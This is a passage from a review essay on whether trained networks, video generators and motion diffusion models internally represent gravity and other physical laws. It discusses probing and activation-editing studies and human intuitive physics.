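A correlation can also miss effects that cancel out. A pendulum with more energy passes a given angle faster, so its velocity is more positive when it swings right and more negative when it swings left. Liao and Cao measure how the prediction changes on a single output coordinate. If that coordinate is velocity, a network that used energy correctly could still have a τ of zero, because the changes for the two directions would cancel. Comparing the magnitudes of the changes would show whether this happened.

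More importantly for gravity, the pendulum's angle and speed are enough to predict its next state. After a short time Δt, a pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω has the velocity

ω_next ≈ ω − (g/L) sin(θ) Δt.

A simulation could apply this formula exactly, compute the energy only to display it, and get a τ of zero on the same test. The result for energy is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a model of dynamics. The quantities that matter are g and the acceleration, −(g/L) sin(θ).

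Neither g nor the acceleration is easy to test in this pendulum. Its g never varied, so no direction in the activations could track it. The acceleration does vary, but once the current velocity is given, it is algebraically tied to the output, so overwriting it can change the prediction whether or not the model uses it. Liao and Cao had the same problem with momentum, which is a sum of velocities in their units. They list a τ of −1.02 for momentum in one system. A correlation cannot be below −1, so this is presumably a different statistic, such as a slope.

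Overwriting the energy may be a more informative test for planets than for pendulums. The average radius of an elliptical orbit is a = −GM/2E, where E is the planet's energy per unit of mass, so a network that continues an ellipse needs E or something equivalent, while one that calculates the force and takes one step doesn't. Liu's team concluded from probes that its orbit networks with long contexts fit ellipses and those with short contexts calculate forces. Overwriting the energy in both kinds of network would be a good check of this conclusion, because only the ones that fit ellipses should be affected.

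Liao and Cao also report that their measure predicts which networks will fail in new conditions. Among the twelve networks with the misleading shortcut, the difference between the two kinds of τ was about −0.13 for the six that failed outside the training conditions and about 0.66 for the six that succeeded. The measure therefore sorted the networks correctly, which the probes couldn't do. The difference also had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy outside the training conditions, but two such groups produce a correlation near 1 almost automatically. The result therefore doesn't show that the measure can predict accuracy in less clear-cut cases.

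### Letting the model run on

These edits tested a single step. If a model has learned the dynamics, one edit to a moving object should change every prediction that follows. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using a network that tracks two colliding discs and carries 192 activations from one time step to the next. They changed one component of one disc's velocity inside the network, then let it predict 12 further steps with no new observations. They took the correct continuation, for comparison, from the simulator that had produced the training data.

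Editing the activations along only four directions was enough to shift the network's output to the new course. Liu and Chen calculated the edit from the discs' current state and the requested change in velocity, so they didn't have to copy activations from a run in which the disc had that velocity. The method also met a standard set in advance, which required it to work on two of three newly trained networks.

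This is better evidence of a working model of motion than a one-step effect, because a wrong velocity would lead to collisions at the wrong times. However, the network had been trained on trajectories with this kind of sudden change in velocity, and when the team edited position instead, the edits failed the checks meant to ensure that they changed only what they should. Velocity is also part of the discs' state, not the law that governs their motion, so the experiment shows that the network's dynamics act on velocity but doesn't alter the dynamics themselves.

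### Comparing a network with a law over a continuous range

A law relates quantities over a whole range of values, and an edit to one value checks only one point. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, compared a network with a law across a continuous range. Their transformer receives the positions of 53 reflective markers on a moving person and predicts what a radar would record. When radar waves bounce off something that moves toward or away from the radar at speed v, their frequency shifts by

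f = 2v / λ,

where λ is the wavelength. This is the Doppler law. Neither v nor f appeared in the training data, so the network had to get the speed from the changing positions.

The team altered the recordings so that every marker moved toward or away from the radar α times as fast, with its sideways motion unchanged. They let α range from −1.16, which reverses the motion, to 1.16, beyond which the person could exceed the speeds that the radar can measure. According to the law, the frequency shift should be multiplied by α as well. If m(α) is the factor by which the network's average frequency changed, the score for agreement is roughly

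1 − Σ(m(α) − α)² / Σα².

The network scored 0.988. A network whose output ignored the alteration would score about −2.2, so this is close agreement.

To find the parts responsible, the team ran the network on the original recording and copied in the activations of selected components from the altered one. Copying nine of the network's 18 components recovered 91% of the score, while copying the other nine left the output almost unchanged. Three components alone brought the score most of the way up, from −2.2 to about 0.50.

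Chen and colleagues also sped up or slowed down only the sideways motion, and the network's output hardly changed. This is consistent with the law, under which sideways motion causes no Doppler shift, at least to a first approximation. The check is useful because a network that responded to any kind of movement could have passed the first test.

The network's information about speed is spread across its attention heads, the components that let one moment in the recording use information from others. A linear probe on any one head in the circuit recovered the speed with an R² of at most 0.21, but a probe on all of them together reached 0.76. Overwriting the speed in a single head would probably have had little effect. Most of the response came from changes in which moments the heads compared. The team suggests that the network estimates speed by comparing positions at two moments, using a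 shorter gap for faster motion.

However, the score compares each altered output with the network's own unaltered output, so it tests whether the frequency is proportional to speed but not whether the factor is 2/λ. A network whose frequencies were all half the correct value would get the same score. The network also stopped following the law closely beyond the range that the radar can measure. The team altered the recordings rather than a speed inside the network, so the experiment identifies the components that carry the response but does not show that any internal value represents speed.

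### Networks trained on the equation itself

The training of a physics-informed neural network (PINN) penalises outputs that violate a known equation, in addition to using any data. In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) built a tool to check whether such a network has an internal structure that mirrors the equation, as one might expect.

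Their main example is Burgers' equation,

u_t + u u_x = ν u_xx,

which describes how the speed u of a simple fluid changes along a line. The subscripts stand for rates of change in time and space, and ν is the viscosity. The tool increases all the weights in one layer by a small random percentage and measures how much each of seven quantities, such as u_x or ν, responds. Viscosity isn't an output, so the tool judges it by its effects on the flow. After 100 repetitions, it assigns each quantity to the layer that most often had the largest effect.

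The network was trained on times from 0 to 1, where its error was 3.9%. Between times 1 and 2, its error was 31.8%, and only one of the seven quantities was still assigned to the same layer. Between times 0.5 and 1.5, two quantities kept the same layer. Patkhedkar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network's internal organisation changes outside the training conditions. But only two quantities kept the same layer between times 0.5 and 0.8, which is within the training range. Many assignments were also decided by small margins. The layer assigned to u_x came first in only 23 of the 100 repetitions, so some of the changes may be noise.

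The layer for viscosity was more consistent, with 69 wins, but increasing its weights usually changed the flow in the opposite direction from raising the viscosity. This may be because viscosity was constant throughout training, so training didn't require the network to represent it as a variable. The same applies to gravity for the launcher that trained under a single gravity. Scaling a whole layer also changes everything that passes through it, so it is much less precise than overwriting one direction in the activations.

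*PhysSAE* (2026) describes a more precise edit for such networks, which removes one feature from the activations just before the output. The output is a weighted sum of these activations, so the edit changes it by exactly the feature's strength times its weight in the sum. This shows how the network produces its output in the last step, but not how it computed the feature.

The clearest result from Patkhedkar and colleagues is behavioural evidence that penalising violations of the law during training made another network obey it only where the penalty applied. They trained it on a spring with friction, again for times from 0 to 1, and its error there was 1.1%. After time 1, the true motion dies away toward zero, but the network predicted that the spring would stop at −1.19.

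### A decisive test for gravity

A convincing test would overwrite g in a network that predicts whole throws and then check every output that the formulas connect with it. For the throw at 20 metres per second and 23.7°, changing g from Earth's 9.81 to the 3.71 of Mars should have these effects:

| Predicted quantity | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Landing distance | 30.0 m | 79.3 m |
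| Flight time | 1.64 s | 4.33 s |
| Greatest height | 3.3 m | 8.7 m |
| Height after 1 second | 3.1 m | 6.2 m |
| Horizontal distance after 1 second | 18.3 m | 18.3 m |
| Speed on landing | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |

Checking only one output wouldn't be enough to show that the edit changed gravity. If the edit had instead raised the internal launch speed to 32.5 metres per second, the ball would also land 79.3 metres away, but after only 2.7 seconds. The last two rows are also needed because they would show whether the edit changed anything besides gravity.

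If a network outputs only aiming angles, the same edit would have to change them correctly at every distance. It should lower the angle from 7.1° to 2.7° for a target at 10 metres, from 14.7° to 5.3° at 20 metres, and from 23.7° to 8.1° at 30 metres. These angles shrink by different factors, so an edit that scaled every angle by the same factor would fail.

Some published tests are much less demanding. *Physics Steering* (2025) adds a direction to the activations of a physics foundation model called Walrus to push its simulations toward a chosen feature. This can show that the direction affects the simulations, but a feature that is simply present or absent gives no numbers to compare with a formula. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) studies a model of a game in which a ball on a string has to land in a cup. It changes, one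 at a time, the eight internal numbers in which the model is supposed to encode factors such as gravity and string length. It then tests whether a classifier can tell the new trajectories from the old ones, which the classifier could do even if the edit made the ball fall upward.

The result closest to a decisive test comes from a video model. In *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a requested value of g to calculate an edit to the model's activations. The gravity measured in the generated videos typically moved about 97% of the way to its target.

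Passing the full test would be strong evidence that the network has the same causal structure as the law, at least over the values of g that the researchers tried. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the edit might have missed other copies of g, come too late in the computation, or targeted g in a network that stores v²/g and v/g instead. Researchers could reduce these doubts by editing several layers and testing other sets of variables that carry the same information.

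The test also requires training data in which gravity varies. The orbit data that Vafa and colleagues used meet this condition in a way, since their stars had different masses. Doubling the star's mass inside the network should double the pull on a planet at every distance, while changing the planet's own mass should have no effect. But doubling the star's mass would have only a small effect on a single prediction. For a planet at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, the next weekly position would move by about 0.0145 astronomical units, or roughly one of the network's 7,000 bins. At Jupiter's distance, it would move by less than a twentieth of a bin. The researcher would therefore need to have the network predict many steps and repeat the edit at each one, because the earlier positions would still reflect the original star. After ten weeks, Jupiter should be about two bins away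 from its original path.

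## What video and motion generators represent about gravity

The orbit and pendulum networks learned from simulations that contained little besides the law in question. Large video models learn from huge collections of recordings where gravity acts in nearly every scene and nobody labels it. Companies increasingly present these models as simulators of the physical world. Researchers have tested this claim by measuring how objects fall in generated videos and by looking for physical quantities in the models' activations.

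### Two ways to learn from video

Most video generators are diffusion models. In training, developers mix a video x₀ with random noise ε,

x_t = √a x₀ + √(1 − a) ε,

where a runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). The network learns to estimate the clean video or the noise from the mixture, and either estimate gives the other. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the finished video, removes a little of the noise accordingly, and repeats this, often for 50 steps or more. A text prompt or a first frame steers the result. Most generators work on a compressed version of the video, called the latent, which a separate network turns back into pictures.

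V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, has an encoder that turns small patches of a video into activations and a second network that predicts the activations of hidden patches from those of visible ones. It doesn't generate videos, and because it predicts activations instead of pixels, it can ignore details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. The size of its prediction error can serve as a measure of surprise. Quanta Magazine (2025) compares an earlier version of the model to infants who are surprised when a board seems to pass through a glass of water.

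### Falling balls in generated videos

In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video diffusion models on simulated two-dimensional mechanics, such as balls flying along parabolas, and then tested them under different conditions. According to *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026), larger models still failed outside the training conditions, and their videos imitated the nearest training example. A model that had seen only fast balls might, for example, speed up a slow one. This is like using the last entry in a range table for any distance beyond it.

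Commercial generators were trained on far more varied motion, but objects in their videos fall too slowly. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave several generators a picture of a ball between 0.5 and 4 metres above the ground and had them continue the scene. The team calculated an effective gravity of 2h/t² from the drop height h and the time t until impact. The averages ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 m/s², close to the Moon's 1.62. Google's Veo 3 had the highest average. Stating the height, the ball's size and the camera's position in the prompt made no consistent difference.

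No single playback speed corrects gravity in all of Wan 5B's videos. Generated video has no guaranteed time scale, so objects might appear to fall too slowly only because the model produces slow motion. The team estimated that Wan 5B's videos should play 2.43 times as fast, which raised the average acceleration to about 10 m/s², but individual videos then ranged from 1.8 to 49 m/s².

The formula also assumes that the ball starts to fall immediately. A ball that hung in the air for 0.55 seconds and then fell one metre as on Earth would get a score of 2.0. The team's two-ball test avoids this problem by dropping identical balls from different heights and comparing how long each takes to fall a distance equal to the lower ball's starting height. Under any constant gravity the times are equal, whatever the playback speed, and a delay that both balls share cancels out. In Veo 3's videos, the upper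 ball took on average 6.7 frames longer, or 0.28 seconds at 24 frames per second. In Wan 5B's, it took 4.2 frames less. Both models' results also varied widely from video to video, so the balls often fell at different rates within the same scene.

Further training on 100 simulated drops of a single ball raised Wan 5B's average gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s² and reduced the average difference between two balls to about one frame. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suggest that the training may have activated some physical knowledge the model already had. Alternatively, the clips could have taught it one curve of distance fallen against time. Two balls that follow this curve would pass the test, even though the training never showed two balls together.

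### Asking for the Moon's gravity

A stronger test is to change gravity and see whether the motion changes with it. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated household scenes, such as a book sliding into a can, under gravities from 1.62 to 24 m/s². They gave ten generators the first frame and a prompt stating the physical values. To measure gravity in a generated video, they reran the simulation with many values of g, keeping everything else fixed, and chose the value that best reproduced the motion of the tracked objects. The matching allows for the generated motion starting late.

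The generated motion hardly followed the requested gravity. Within a scene, the rank correlation between requested and measured gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16 for the ten models, compared with 0.77 for correct simulated videos. MiniMax-H3 had the smallest typical error in gravity, at 74%, while the same procedure gave an error of 3.6% on correct videos. Part of that gap may come from a rule that counts unmeasurable motion as 100% wrong. In one MiniMax-H3 video that was supposed to show the Moon's gravity, the motion matched 11.8 m/s².

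These results show that the models don't match the law across its range when a prompt sets the conditions. But the failure could be in how the prompt controls the motion. Few captions in ordinary training data state gravity in metres per second squared, so a generator could have a usable internal quantity for gravity but no way to set it from a number in the text. When Li and colleagues trained one model on their simulations and added a component that encodes the numbers in the prompt, its error in gravity on new types of interaction fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, which is still a large error.

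Correct outcomes were poor evidence of correct motion. In 929 of the 2,385 cases where the team checked both, the outcome was right, such as one object touching another, despite a large error in gravity. Only 48 cases had nearly the right gravity and the wrong outcome. The target-hitting argument has the same weakness because it also relies on outcomes.

Visual quality is also a poor guide to physical accuracy. A still image of the first frame scored better than all ten generators on several standard measures of similarity to the correct video. *RigidBench* (2026) tested eight models, including Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0, and the two versions of Seedance had the most accurate object paths but the lowest visual similarity. In *PVBench* (2026), the newer Seedance 2.5 did best overall, but in one set-up it scored 92 and 83 on how well the video's content matched the request and only 30 to 56 on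 four physical measures. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight models on 40 tasks, from mechanics to surface tension, and also found a gap between smooth, coherent motion and physically correct motion.

### Speed, direction and impossible events in V-JEPA 2

A model that produces bad videos could still represent physics internally. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for physical quantities in V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in hidden pixels. They fitted linear probes to every layer's activations, using videos of a simulated ball that moved in a straight line, either at constant speed or with an acceleration they imposed.

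Probes could read the ball's speed and the magnitude of its acceleration from the earliest layers. They could read its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At about the same depth, probes also began to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as a cube turning into a cone or an object vanishing. In V-JEPA 2, their accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to 85–95%. When the team stopped attention heads at this depth from combining nearby patches and frames, the R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while the ability to classify still images hardly changed.

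Joseph and colleagues argue that the networks don't work like a physics engine, a program that stores a few variables such as velocity and reuses them for every calculation. Acceleration was readable as early as velocity, so the networks apparently don't calculate velocity first. The overlap between the activations that carry direction and those that separate possible from impossible events is no greater than chance would predict. Changing the direction that a probe reads required editing dozens of dimensions together.

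None of this rules out a physics engine. A network can calculate acceleration from three positions without a separate step for velocity, as the orbit network does. A cube that turns into a cone is impossible whichever way it is moving, so a physics engine would hardly need direction to make that judgement. A network could also spread a variable over many dimensions and still use it in the same way. The edits are also hard to interpret because the team judged them by what a probe read afterwards, which doesn't show whether V-JEPA 2 would have predicted a different motion.

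The study is good evidence that these networks extract the state of a moving object from video. It provides little evidence about whether they represent gravity, because the ball's acceleration was an arbitrary setting that differed between videos, and a network can represent acceleration without representing its cause.

### Impossible events inside video generators

Esmati and colleagues asked the same question about generators. To get a generator to process a real video, they ran the generation process backwards, from the video to noise in 100 small steps, and recorded the activations along the way. They then trained a linear probe on these activations to classify each video as possible or impossible.

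The probes were right 81% of the time for the generator Wan 1.3B, averaged across two benchmarks, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. A probe on the latent, the compressed video that the generator receives, did no better than chance. The team concluded from this that the generator constructs the physical information itself, and subtitled the paper *When Video Diffusion Models Know More Than They Show*. On a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, accuracy was only about 55% to 68% for every model.

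The activations also held more specific information. On Kang's videos of balls flying along parabolas, linear probes recovered the launch position almost perfectly in all three generators tested, and the launch velocity with an R² between 0.88 and about 1. Both quantities describe the ball's state rather than the strength of gravity.

The subtitle compares two different tasks. The probes measure how a generator responds to a complete video from another source, while the complaints about physics concern videos the generator makes itself. Most people can tell that a film of a falling cup is running backwards, but few could draw each frame of the fall correctly. A generator could likewise detect physically impossible events without having a rule for producing possible ones.

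To see which parts of the network matter for generation, the team added noise to one block of layers at a time and measured how much the probes' plausibility scores fell for the resulting video. In Wan, noise in the early blocks lowered the scores most, although the probes worked best on later blocks. But adding noise to a whole block is too coarse to isolate the components that handle physics.

### Reading gravity from a thrown ball

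The most direct search for gravity inside video generators is *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* by Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026). They simulated 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls, and a thrown ball. They varied gravity from throw to throw but kept it very weak, between 0.14 and 0.26 m/s², so that the ball would stay in the air for the whole 3.4-second clip.

The team added a known amount of noise to each video, ran the generator once on the result, and averaged the activations at the ball's location. For inputs that were half video and half noise, the table compares linear probes on those activations with probes on the input itself.

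| Generator | Gravity, from activations (R²) | Gravity, from input (R²) | Launch angle, from activations (R²) | Launch angle, from input (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.18 |

An R² of 0.92 means a typical error of about 0.01 m/s² in this narrow range. At the lowest noise level the team tried, the activations still led by 0.40 to 0.69 for both quantities in all three generators. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the generators construct the physical information while removing the noise.

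The result for Wan and CogVideoX is impressive because gravity shows up only in how the ball's motion changes over time. Even the activations for a single moment predicted gravity fairly well (R² between 0.41 and 0.81 across the three generators), while the clean latent for the same moment gave an R² of at most 0.12. The generators must therefore combine information from different moments and store the result at the ball's location.

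The comparison with the input is less convincing. For gravity, the probe received the input averaged over the whole clip. Shuffling the frames would leave this average unchanged, so the probe cannot follow the ball's path. For the same launch, the ball ends up 68 centimetres lower under the strongest gravity than under the weakest, so anyone who tracked it in the clean video could work out g. A low score for the averaged input therefore doesn't show that the input lacks information about gravity.

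The gravities in the test were also far from those in ordinary footage, at most a sixth of the Moon's, so the generators probably did not recognise familiar throws. It also means that the probes may have picked up how strongly the path curves in the picture, which is all that is needed to continue the path. That curvature is enough to recover g when the camera and the time scale are the same in every video, as they were here.

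Kneifl and colleagues also tested whether the generators use the information that the probes decode, but only for the direction of a rolling ball. In cases where the ball would roll left, they pushed the activations toward "right" during the early, noisy steps. In all three generators, this reversed the ball's direction more often than a prompt did, while pushing toward "left" never reversed it. The ball's direction is part of its state and doesn't depend on gravity on a level floor, so a successful edit doesn't show that the generators use a value for g. The team could not reliably steer other quantities.

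### The model's own estimate

Studies like these compare a probe on the model's activations with a probe on its input, or with the quality of its output. A diffusion model also estimates the finished result at every step, and Ghorbani (2026) argues in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* that this estimate is the fair comparison. Ghorbani set out to show that such models have hidden physical knowledge but found almost none.

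The experiments use models that turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into several seconds of movement by a human figure. The main one, MDM, outputs joint positions, so Ghorbani could calculate the physics of any motion exactly, both for the finished result and for the estimate at any earlier generation step. MDM learned from recordings of real people, and no simulator enforces gravity.

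At each step, MDM computes its estimate from its last layer by a fixed linear formula and combines it with a second estimate made without the text. Everything the estimate reveals about the finished motion must therefore already be in the activations and the noisy input. In information theory, this is the data-processing inequality. If y is a property of the finished motion, x̂₀ the estimate, h the activations, x_t the noisy input and u the text, then

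I(y; x̂₀) ≤ I(y; h, x_t) ≤ I(y; x_t, u),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The first part says that processing the activations into an estimate can't add information about y. The second says that processing the input into activations can't add any either.

A linear probe can still do better on the activations than on the estimate. Suppose the estimate contains a ball's sideways and upward velocities, 3 and 4 metres per second. Its speed is 5, the square root of 3² + 4², but no linear formula gives the speed for balls moving in every direction. If an earlier layer has computed the speed, a linear probe will find it there but not in the estimate. This doesn't mean the estimate lacks information about the speed, since anyone can calculate it from the two velocities.

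Ghorbani therefore gave the estimate and the activations equally flexible readouts, including small neural networks, and tuned them all in the same way. The readout of the estimate also received physical quantities calculated from the estimated joints. Ghorbani measured how much better a readout could predict the finished motion from the estimate and a layer's activations together than from the estimate alone.

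One of the targets was balance. A walking body is in balance if a point slightly ahead of its centre of mass lies above its feet. The distance from the centre of mass to that point is the body's velocity divided by √(g/h), where h is the height of the centre of mass. At 1.3 metres per second and a height of 1 metre, the distance is 42 centimetres. After a fifth of the generation steps, a linear probe on the best layer predicted the final balance with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a linear probe on the estimate. By the usual reasoning, the layer contained information about the final balance that the estimate did not. The table gives the results for the same model, a 50-step version of MDM, after careful tuning.

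| Property of the finished motion | Estimate alone | Layer alone | Both | Gain from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (R²) | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| Feet off the ground (AUC) | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 | −0.004 |
| Fall rate of jumps (R²) | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 | +0.077 |

AUC is the chance that a readout ranks a random frame with both feet off the ground above a random frame with a foot on it, so 0.5 is guessing. Adding a layer's activations to the readout improved the scores for balance and for being off the ground by at most 0.01 in any of the three models tested. To check that the method could detect a small gain, Ghorbani hid an artificial signal in a layer's activations that could raise a linear readout's R² for balance by 0.005, and the method detected it.

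The comparison also depends on the amount of data. In a pilot study with only 64 prompts, balance calculated directly from the estimate outperformed a linear probe on the layers, but the probe did better with more prompts. A probe on hundreds of activations needs many examples, so a comparison based on a few hundred videos could favour either method.

### The fall rate of jumps

Gravity is the one clear exception. Ghorbani fitted a parabola to the height of the body's centre of mass during each stretch off the ground and took the acceleration from the curve. MDM does well in stretches where the body really falls. On a set of jump prompts, the 50-step version's median acceleration was between 9.5 and 9.8 m/s². This is far better than the falling balls in generated videos, perhaps because MDM was trained on recordings with a fixed frame rate and a known scale, while video collections include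 slow motion. MDM's more common failure is floating, in which the figure walks a few centimetres above the floor.

Floating bodies can distort a study of gravity. In the first set of motions, at least three quarters of the frames came from floating bodies, whose fitted gravity was near zero. A linear probe predicted the fitted gravity with an R² of 0.82, but mostly by distinguishing floating from falling. Among falling bodies, the tuned readout of a layer reached an R² of only 0.43, even on a larger set of jumps.

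On those jumps, a fifth of the way through generation, adding a layer to the estimate improved the prediction of the fall rate by 0.077. The gain was about the same in a second version of MDM. It remained when the readout also received the text, and when Ghorbani kept only frames in which the estimate already showed the body in the air. In a third model, MotionDiffuse, the gain was 0.025 and disappeared in one of two repetitions. In MDM, the gain fell to 0.043 after two fifths of the steps and below 0.02 after three fifths. It must reach zero by the end, because the last estimate determines the finished motion.

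The layers therefore carry a little information about the coming fall that no readout recovered from the estimate. Fall rates in these jumps had a standard deviation of 2.2 m/s², so the layer reduces the typical error only from about 1.8 to 1.7 m/s².

It's also doubtful that this information amounts to knowledge of gravity. If a model applied Earth's gravity exactly, every jump would fall at 9.81 m/s², and the only variation left for a probe to predict would be measurement error. Real jumps, measured in the same way, vary by 0.7 to 1.0 m/s². Much of the variation in MDM's jumps is therefore error in the model's motion, and a layer that helps predict this variation carries information about how a particular jump will turn out, including how far its acceleration will be from 9.81 m/s².

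### What the challenge leaves standing

By Ghorbani's argument, the claim that a diffusion model "knows more than it shows" is either trivial or much harder to establish. It is trivial if it means only that the model's activations and input contain at least as much information as its estimate, which is true of every diffusion model. The more interesting claim is that the activations contain something useful that an equally good readout of the estimate can't recover. Neither Esmati's team nor Kneifl's compared equally good readouts of the activations and the estimate.

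The claim that generators construct physical knowledge missing from their input is weaker still. Ghorbani repeated the test in which plausibility had seemed absent from Wan's latent. Averaging over the whole video again gave chance results, as did every linear readout that kept the frames in order. But when Ghorbani divided the picture into a 4 × 4 grid and measured how much each cell changed from frame to frame, a linear readout picked the possible video out of a pair 78% of the time, so the latent already contained evidence of impossible events. The same readout was only 62% accurate on single videos, so Wan's layers may well make that evidence much easier to use.

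The pixels of a video contain all the information about a ball's path. A network that turns them into one number for the strength of gravity has made that information easier to use, which is a real achievement and most of what a physicist would do with the recording. Kneifl's results for single moments suggest that Wan and CogVideoX do something like this. The data-processing inequality is not an objection, because it concerns the amount of information, not its form.

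The challenge also doesn't affect experiments that change a model's activations and measure the finished video. For example, Wang and colleagues successfully edited gravity in a video model, and their result didn't depend on whether a probe had beaten the model's estimate. It remains the best evidence that a video generator can have an internal quantity that works like g.

Ghorbani's conclusion covers only models of human movement, and a more powerful readout might still find something in the layers that the estimate lacks. For video, the obvious next experiment is to take Kneifl's thrown balls, turn the generator's estimate at each step into pictures, track the ball and calculate g from its path. If the activations predicted gravity better than both this calculation and a tuned readout of the same estimate, the generator would have information about gravity that its estimate did not yet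 show.

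## From competence to a stated law

A video generator may contain a quantity that works like g, but it outputs only pictures, so it cannot state the law. In both people and networks, the ability to perform as a law requires can occur without the ability to state it, and vice versa.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. Many people can make good jokes but can't give a recipe for making them. Ryle rejected the idea that people act skilfully by first consulting a rule. People can consult a rule well or badly, so if every skilled act required consulting a rule first, consulting that rule would require consulting another, and so on without end.

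This refutes only a crude version of the target-hitting argument, in which the thrower looks up the law and then follows it. A thrower could have an internal quantity that functions as g/v² without looking up the law, much as a speaker can know a language's grammar tacitly without reciting its rules.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Ryle in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, someone who knows how to hit a target knows, of some way of throwing, that it is a way to hit the target. Even if they are right, a thrower can know this without knowing the law, because "23.7° is a way to hit a target at 30 metres" is just an entry in the range table.

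### Good throwers with bad theories

In 1980 McCloskey, Caramazza and Green asked university students to draw the paths of moving objects. Over half of the students showed striking misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses. In the best-known problem, a ball shoots through a curved tube lying flat on a table, and the student draws the ball's path after it leaves the tube. The correct path is a straight line, because nothing pushes the ball sideways any more. In studies of this kind, about 36% of the drawn paths were curved, and 49% were curved among people who had never studied physics. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* compares the students' answers to a medieval theory in which a moving body carries an "impetus" that gradually runs out.

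One reply is that drawing on paper is an unnatural task. *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* (Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson, 1985) used the same tube but asked people to pick out the natural path from a set that included impossible ones. Adults who saw the ball moving did better than those who saw only still pictures of the paths. The adults evidently had some information about how balls move that they couldn't use with a still picture.

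But seeing the motion doesn't always help. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) ran five experiments on thrown balls. When tested on paper, up to half of the participants thought that a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the hand. A ball thrown at 20 metres per second and 23.7° actually slows to 18.3 metres per second at the top of its path and returns to 20 only as it lands. Participants made the same mistake with animations when the ball left the hand at a shallow angle, and they accepted paths with very odd shapes.

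Acting out the problem doesn't always correct the error either. Michael McCloskey reported in 1983 on students who walked across a room and tried to drop a golf ball onto a target on the floor. About half of them let go directly above the target, although a ball released 1 metre up at a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second lands almost 70 centimetres past the point of release.

Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the tube problem to college students and to children between 4 and 12. The youngest children did as well as the college students, while schoolchildren made more mistakes than either. Children get much better at throwing and catching over those years, but whatever improves those skills doesn't seem to improve their drawings.

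Some psychologists doubt that the wrong answers come from a theory. They think people answer a new problem by extending remembered cases, then justify the answer with something like impetus. If so, a person's explanation is poor evidence of how they reached the answer, and even poorer evidence of how they throw.

Researchers can't test for an implicit model of gravity by asking people to describe a ball's flight, because someone who describes it wrongly may still throw well. A skilled thrower's wrong description is therefore not evidence against such a model.

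### Physical variables from a narrow bottleneck

Most trained networks can't answer questions about physics at all, so researchers have to extract the law themselves. Three studies from 2018 to 2022 established the general approach.

Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built a network called SciNet. Its encoder compresses observations into a few internal variables, and its decoder answers a question using only those variables. In one task, the network received 50 positions of a simulated damped pendulum over five seconds and had to predict its position at a given time within ten seconds. Its typical error was below 2% of the starting swing. The network had three internal variables for this task. After training, one varied with the damping, another varied with the strength of the restoring force (for a real pendulum, gravity divided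 by length), and the third stayed nearly constant.

In another task, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. The directions came from a simulation of 3,665 weekly observations. SciNet's two internal variables were combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. Iten and colleagues compare this with Copernicus's move to a Sun-centred system.

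The designers had set up the task to make this the natural solution. They allowed each internal variable to change only by a fixed amount per week. Variables based on the planets' angles seen from the Sun obey this restriction, because the simulated planets move in circles, with the Earth advancing 6.9° every week and Mars 3.7°. Mars's angle seen from the Earth breaks it, because the planet appears to speed up, slow down and sometimes move backwards. The real Mars would have broken the restriction even seen from the Sun, because its angle changes about 45% faster at its closest point to the Sun than at its farthest.

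The pendulum result also depends partly on the set-up. The simulation varied damping and restoring force independently, and the training favoured internal variables that are independent of each other. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to choose the standard for a good representation.

SciNet produces a short list of variables, but it doesn't produce a law either. The team recognised the variables by plotting them against quantities that physicists already used. The rule that turns damping and restoring force into a future position remains implicit in the decoder's weights.

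### Formulas from a graph network

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained a graph network on simulated bodies that attract or repel one another. The graph network treats each body as a point connected to the others. For every pair of bodies, one small network computes a list of numbers called a message. Another small network takes the sum of the messages a body receives and computes that body's acceleration. To get the rule itself, the team then ran symbolic regression on the messages.

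Splitting the problem makes the search for a formula feasible. Suppose there are a billion candidate formulas for the message and a billion for the step from the summed messages to the acceleration. Testing every combination would take 10¹⁸ trials. With a trained network, researchers can search for each formula separately, which takes two billion trials.

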